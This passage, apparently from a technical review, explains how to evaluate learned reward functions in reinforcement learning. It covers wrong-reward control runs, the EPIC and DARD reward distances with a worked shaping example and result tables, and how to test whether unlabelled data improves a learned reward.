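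They recommend training on wrong rewards as a routine control, which would be useful in many of the experiments with learned rewards. A simulated hopping robot trained on Dong and colleagues' learned reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, but this is good evidence for the learned reward only if a wrong one would have led to a much lower score. ORIL's tests included a crude control of this kind, which gave a reward of 1 for demonstrations and 0 for the archive. In the sliding task, the control scored about a quarter as much as ORIL, so the reward clearly mattered. In the banana-stacking task, it scored about four fifths as much, so most of the score didn't depend on ORIL's reward.

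### Comparing the rewards themselves

A more direct approach compares the learned reward with the true one without training a policy. Subtracting one from the other would count harmless scaling and shaping as errors. In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) that ignores both. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) describes EPIC and proposes a successor.

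EPIC applies to rewards R(s, a, s′) that can depend on the state, the action and the next state. It has two steps:

1. Replace each reward by R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)], where E averages over states S and S′ and actions A, all drawn independently. This removes any shaping.
2. Compute the correlation ρ between the two resulting rewards over a set of test transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2).

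The distance is 0 for rewards that are equivalent on the test transitions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

As an example, suppose there are two states, "road" and "home", γ is 0.9, and the action doesn't matter. The true reward is 1 for any step that ends at home. A second reward adds shaping with Φ = 0 on the road and Φ = 10 at home:

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward | Either reward after step 1 |
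|---|---|---|---|
| Road to road | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Road to home | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Home to home | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Home to road | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |

Under the shaped reward, steps from the road earn 5 on average, steps from home earn −5, and all steps together average 0. For a step from road to home, the formula gives 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5. The true reward averages 0.5 from either state, so the formula gives 1 + 0.45 − 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.5 as well. The last column is the same for both rewards, so their EPIC distance is 0. Without applying the formula first, the correlation would be 0.71 and the distance 0.38, even though both rewards have the same best policy.

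The first step pairs every state with every other, including states that can't follow each other. Real drives never include a car jumping across town in one time step, so a reward learned from them gives such a jump an arbitrary value. Wulfe and colleagues therefore draw the next states from a model of the environment. Their distance, DARD (dynamics-aware reward distance), is still unaffected by shaping, but it evaluates the learned reward only on steps that are possible or nearly so.

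They compared the two distances in a task where an agent has to dodge bouncing balls and in another where a simulated arm reaches for a target. One reward came from regression on scores and another from comparisons between trajectories. The scores in the regression included shaping. These results use test transitions from random actions and are averages over five runs:

| Reward | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: policy's return | Arm: EPIC | Arm: DARD | Arm: policy's return |
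|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| True, with shaping | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Learned from scores | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC placed both learned rewards for the ball task about as far from the true reward as an unrelated reward would be, although both produced good policies. For the arm task, it ranked the two learned rewards in the wrong order. DARD ranked them correctly in both tasks, but the size of the gap between its distances was less informative. In the arm task, the return was 82.3 with the better reward and 32.8 with the worse one, while the distance rose only from 0.050 to 0.064.

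In the ball task, a policy's return is a poor guide to the accuracy of the reward it was trained on. The true reward produced the worst of the four policies, presumably because it gives the learner little guidance before it reaches the goal.

Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD works badly when all the steps available from a state earn almost the same reward, because small errors in the learned reward then dominate the comparison. This could easily happen in driving, where the distance to the destination barely changes in a tenth of a second. DARD also assumes that the environment stays the same. EPIC doesn't, so it is better suited to rewards that will be reused with different dynamics, as long as those rewards are reliable on unfamiliar steps.

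### Detecting a gain from unlabelled data

To test whether an archive improves a reward, an experimenter could learn the reward from the same labels with and without the archive, then measure the DARD distance from each result to the true reward. Both measurements should use the same test transitions, taken from neither training set, because the distance depends on which transitions are used. On the arm, the reward learned from scores had a distance of 0.050 on transitions from random actions and 0.184 on transitions from an expert. The test set also needs rare events such as crashes, because without them a reward with the wrong collision weight may look perfect.

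This test would suit MESSI's highway experiment. If the unlabelled drives correct the false preference for the left, they should reduce the distance. If the similarities also matter, the distance should fall further than it does with a plain penalty on large weights.

Shaping doesn't affect EPIC or DARD distance, so neither would improve if an archive only helped to rule out shaped versions of the true reward. Both do change when the penalties for actions that the expert avoids change, even if the best policy stays the same. In this respect they are stricter than inverse learning error, which is zero for any reward whose best policy earns as much as the expert. They are also stricter than the score in Kim and colleagues' grid experiment, which would be perfect for a constant reward. The first step in computing either distance turns a constant reward into zero everywhere, which leaves its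 correlation with the true reward undefined, so it wouldn't be counted as accurate.

When the true reward is unknown, as it is for most human preferences, researchers can check the learned reward against held-out labels instead, as in the tests of PerSPL. This doesn't involve a policy, but it tests the reward only on the kinds of answers that people compared.

A policy's score can still be a fair test of the learned reward if the experimenter separates the archive's two roles, as training data for the reward and as training data for the policy. Two policies should train on the same recorded behaviour, including the whole archive, and differ only in their reward, with one reward learned from the unlabelled data as well and the other without it. Konyushkova and colleagues' comparison of reward models trained with and without unlabelled frames comes close to this design. Runs with zero, random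 and reversed rewards would show how much the score depends on the reward. If those runs score as well as a run with the true reward, policy scores on that dataset can't reveal a gain in reward accuracy, however large.
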